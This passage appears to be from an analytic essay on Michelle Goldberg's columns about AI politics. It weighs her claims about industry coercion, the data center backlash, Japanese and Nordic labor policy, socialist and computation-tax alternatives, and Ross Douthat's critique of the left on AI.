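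Goldberg calls the industry's message "coercive and bullying" and paraphrases it as a demand that people adopt AI on the companies' terms or be left behind forever. Coercion is a fair word when people can't easily refuse a system, such as one that their employer requires, that their insurer uses to judge a claim or that a grocery store uses to set prices from their personal data. The word fits much less well when people choose to use ChatGPT for recipes.

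Goldberg then argues that technology billionaires would be more careful about announcing that their inventions will cause mass unemployment if they needed the public's approval. She takes their openness as a sign that they don't feel constrained by it, and that America's "democratic feedback loop" has broken. She also treats warnings of extinction as admissions that count against the people who make them. Other readings are possible. An executive who expects mass unemployment and keeps quiet would deserve more blame, and some forecasts may be aimed at investors, who like the idea of lower labor costs.

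Some industry leaders have also tried to make the prospect more acceptable. Douthat, a conservative colleague of Goldberg's at the Times, points out in *The left need sharper AI politics* that Altman has funded an experiment with universal basic income and that Musk has promised a "universal high income". He thinks some of the Silicon Valley elite want such a bargain to keep the social peace. If so, they are paying some attention to public anger, although promising an income costs nothing until there is a tax law to fund it.

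Events after May tested the feedback loop. In August, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused permits for new data centers until regulators could audit their effects on electricity, water and local communities. Waldman (2026), in *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash*, notes that Abbott had spent years promoting Texas to the industry, and counts him among the politicians who changed position as the backlash grew. Ford (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics*, shares Goldberg's view of the industry's message but is more hopeful about the result. Ford argues that AI companies gleefully sold their products as harmful to ordinary people, and that ordinary people made sure there were consequences.

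Several executives also told the political writer Matthew Yglesias in private that they expected anti-AI populism to be a major issue in the 2028 election, a forecast he doubts. Goldberg was therefore too pessimistic about local and state politics, where residents can object to a particular building. But her complaint still applies to layoffs, insurance decisions and surveillance, which a pause on permits does not address.

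### What Goldberg would do about it

The foreign examples in Goldberg's May column show what she favors, though she doesn't offer a program. Her main source, former Biden administration economic official Bharat Ramamurti, describes how Japan uses public funding and regulation to encourage companies to complement workers with AI instead of replacing them. In the Nordic countries, workers often have a formal role in deciding how employers introduce AI, and can demand something in exchange for accepting it. Ramamurti told her that the United States lacks such institutions because of the labor movement's destruction, which began under Ronald Reagan.

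To show that worker power doesn't stop progress, Goldberg mentions that Norway had just introduced self-driving buses on public roads, but she doesn't say what happened to the drivers. French evidence suggests that strong labor institutions offer only partial protection. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Rules that protect existing employees may do little for graduates looking for work.

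The World Socialist Web Site rejects Goldberg's approach from the left. Its chatbot, Socialism AI, generated a reply to the May column. The reply accepts her facts but calls her remedy a "placebo". It argues that AI layoffs are "capitalism functioning with new weapons", not evidence of a broken feedback loop. It also argues that Nordic workers who bargain over AI are only negotiating the terms of their displacement, and that a moratorium on data centers would freeze a useful technology without restoring any jobs. The site calls for no layoffs due to AI, a shorter working week with no loss of pay, and the expropriation of the big technology companies, to be run as public utilities under workers' democratic control.

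The objection about ownership has some force. If shareholders keep most of the gains, regulation can soften the losses without giving workers much of the new wealth. But bargaining can still help a worker who gets retraining or another year's wages from it. Public ownership would also carry a danger that matters a great deal to Goldberg, because a federal takeover of the AI companies now would give their surveillance tools to a president she regards as an aspiring autocrat. The socialists have in mind ownership under a workers' government, which they would first have to bring to power.

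Some proposals fall between these positions. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* calls for a tax on AI computation, which would give the public a share of the profits and make companies pay more of their energy and environmental costs. It also supports "Public AI", systems built for public benefit and controlled by the public. A computation tax would address Goldberg's worry about distribution more directly than the Japanese and Nordic policies do, because it would raise money even from companies that employ almost nobody.

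### Does Goldberg underestimate AI?

Douthat mainly complains that progressives dismiss AI's abilities and have lost touch with how fast it is improving. He adds that they often also warn that fascists and plutocrats will use this supposedly useless technology to oppress the world. Transformer, a publication about AI, gives examples in *The left is missing out on AI*. The writer Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", while Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in *The AI Con*, say that it won't replace people's jobs but will make them much worse. Transformer finds it contradictory to say that bosses will replace workers with something that can't do the work.

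Douthat doesn't name Goldberg, and this criticism mostly doesn't fit her. She doesn't say in any of the three columns that AI cannot think or that it only predicts the next word. She expects its effect on employment to get worse, she took the forecasting startup Mantic seriously, and she fears AI surveillance because she thinks it works. She comes closest to dismissing the technology in her joke about porn and shopping, but the same column also credits AI with medical uses.

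Douthat's other complaint, that the left has no clear aim, is harder for her to answer. He asks whether the left wants to preserve human jobs, for the sake of dignity and political power, or to tax the wealth AI creates and pay people an income without work. Goldberg leans toward the first when she praises Japan and toward the second when she regrets that America has no way to distribute AI's benefits to the public. The two aims are compatible as long as employers still need people. Japan's policy depends on a person and an AI system doing some work better together than the system does alone, and Goldberg doesn't say what she would want if that work ran out.
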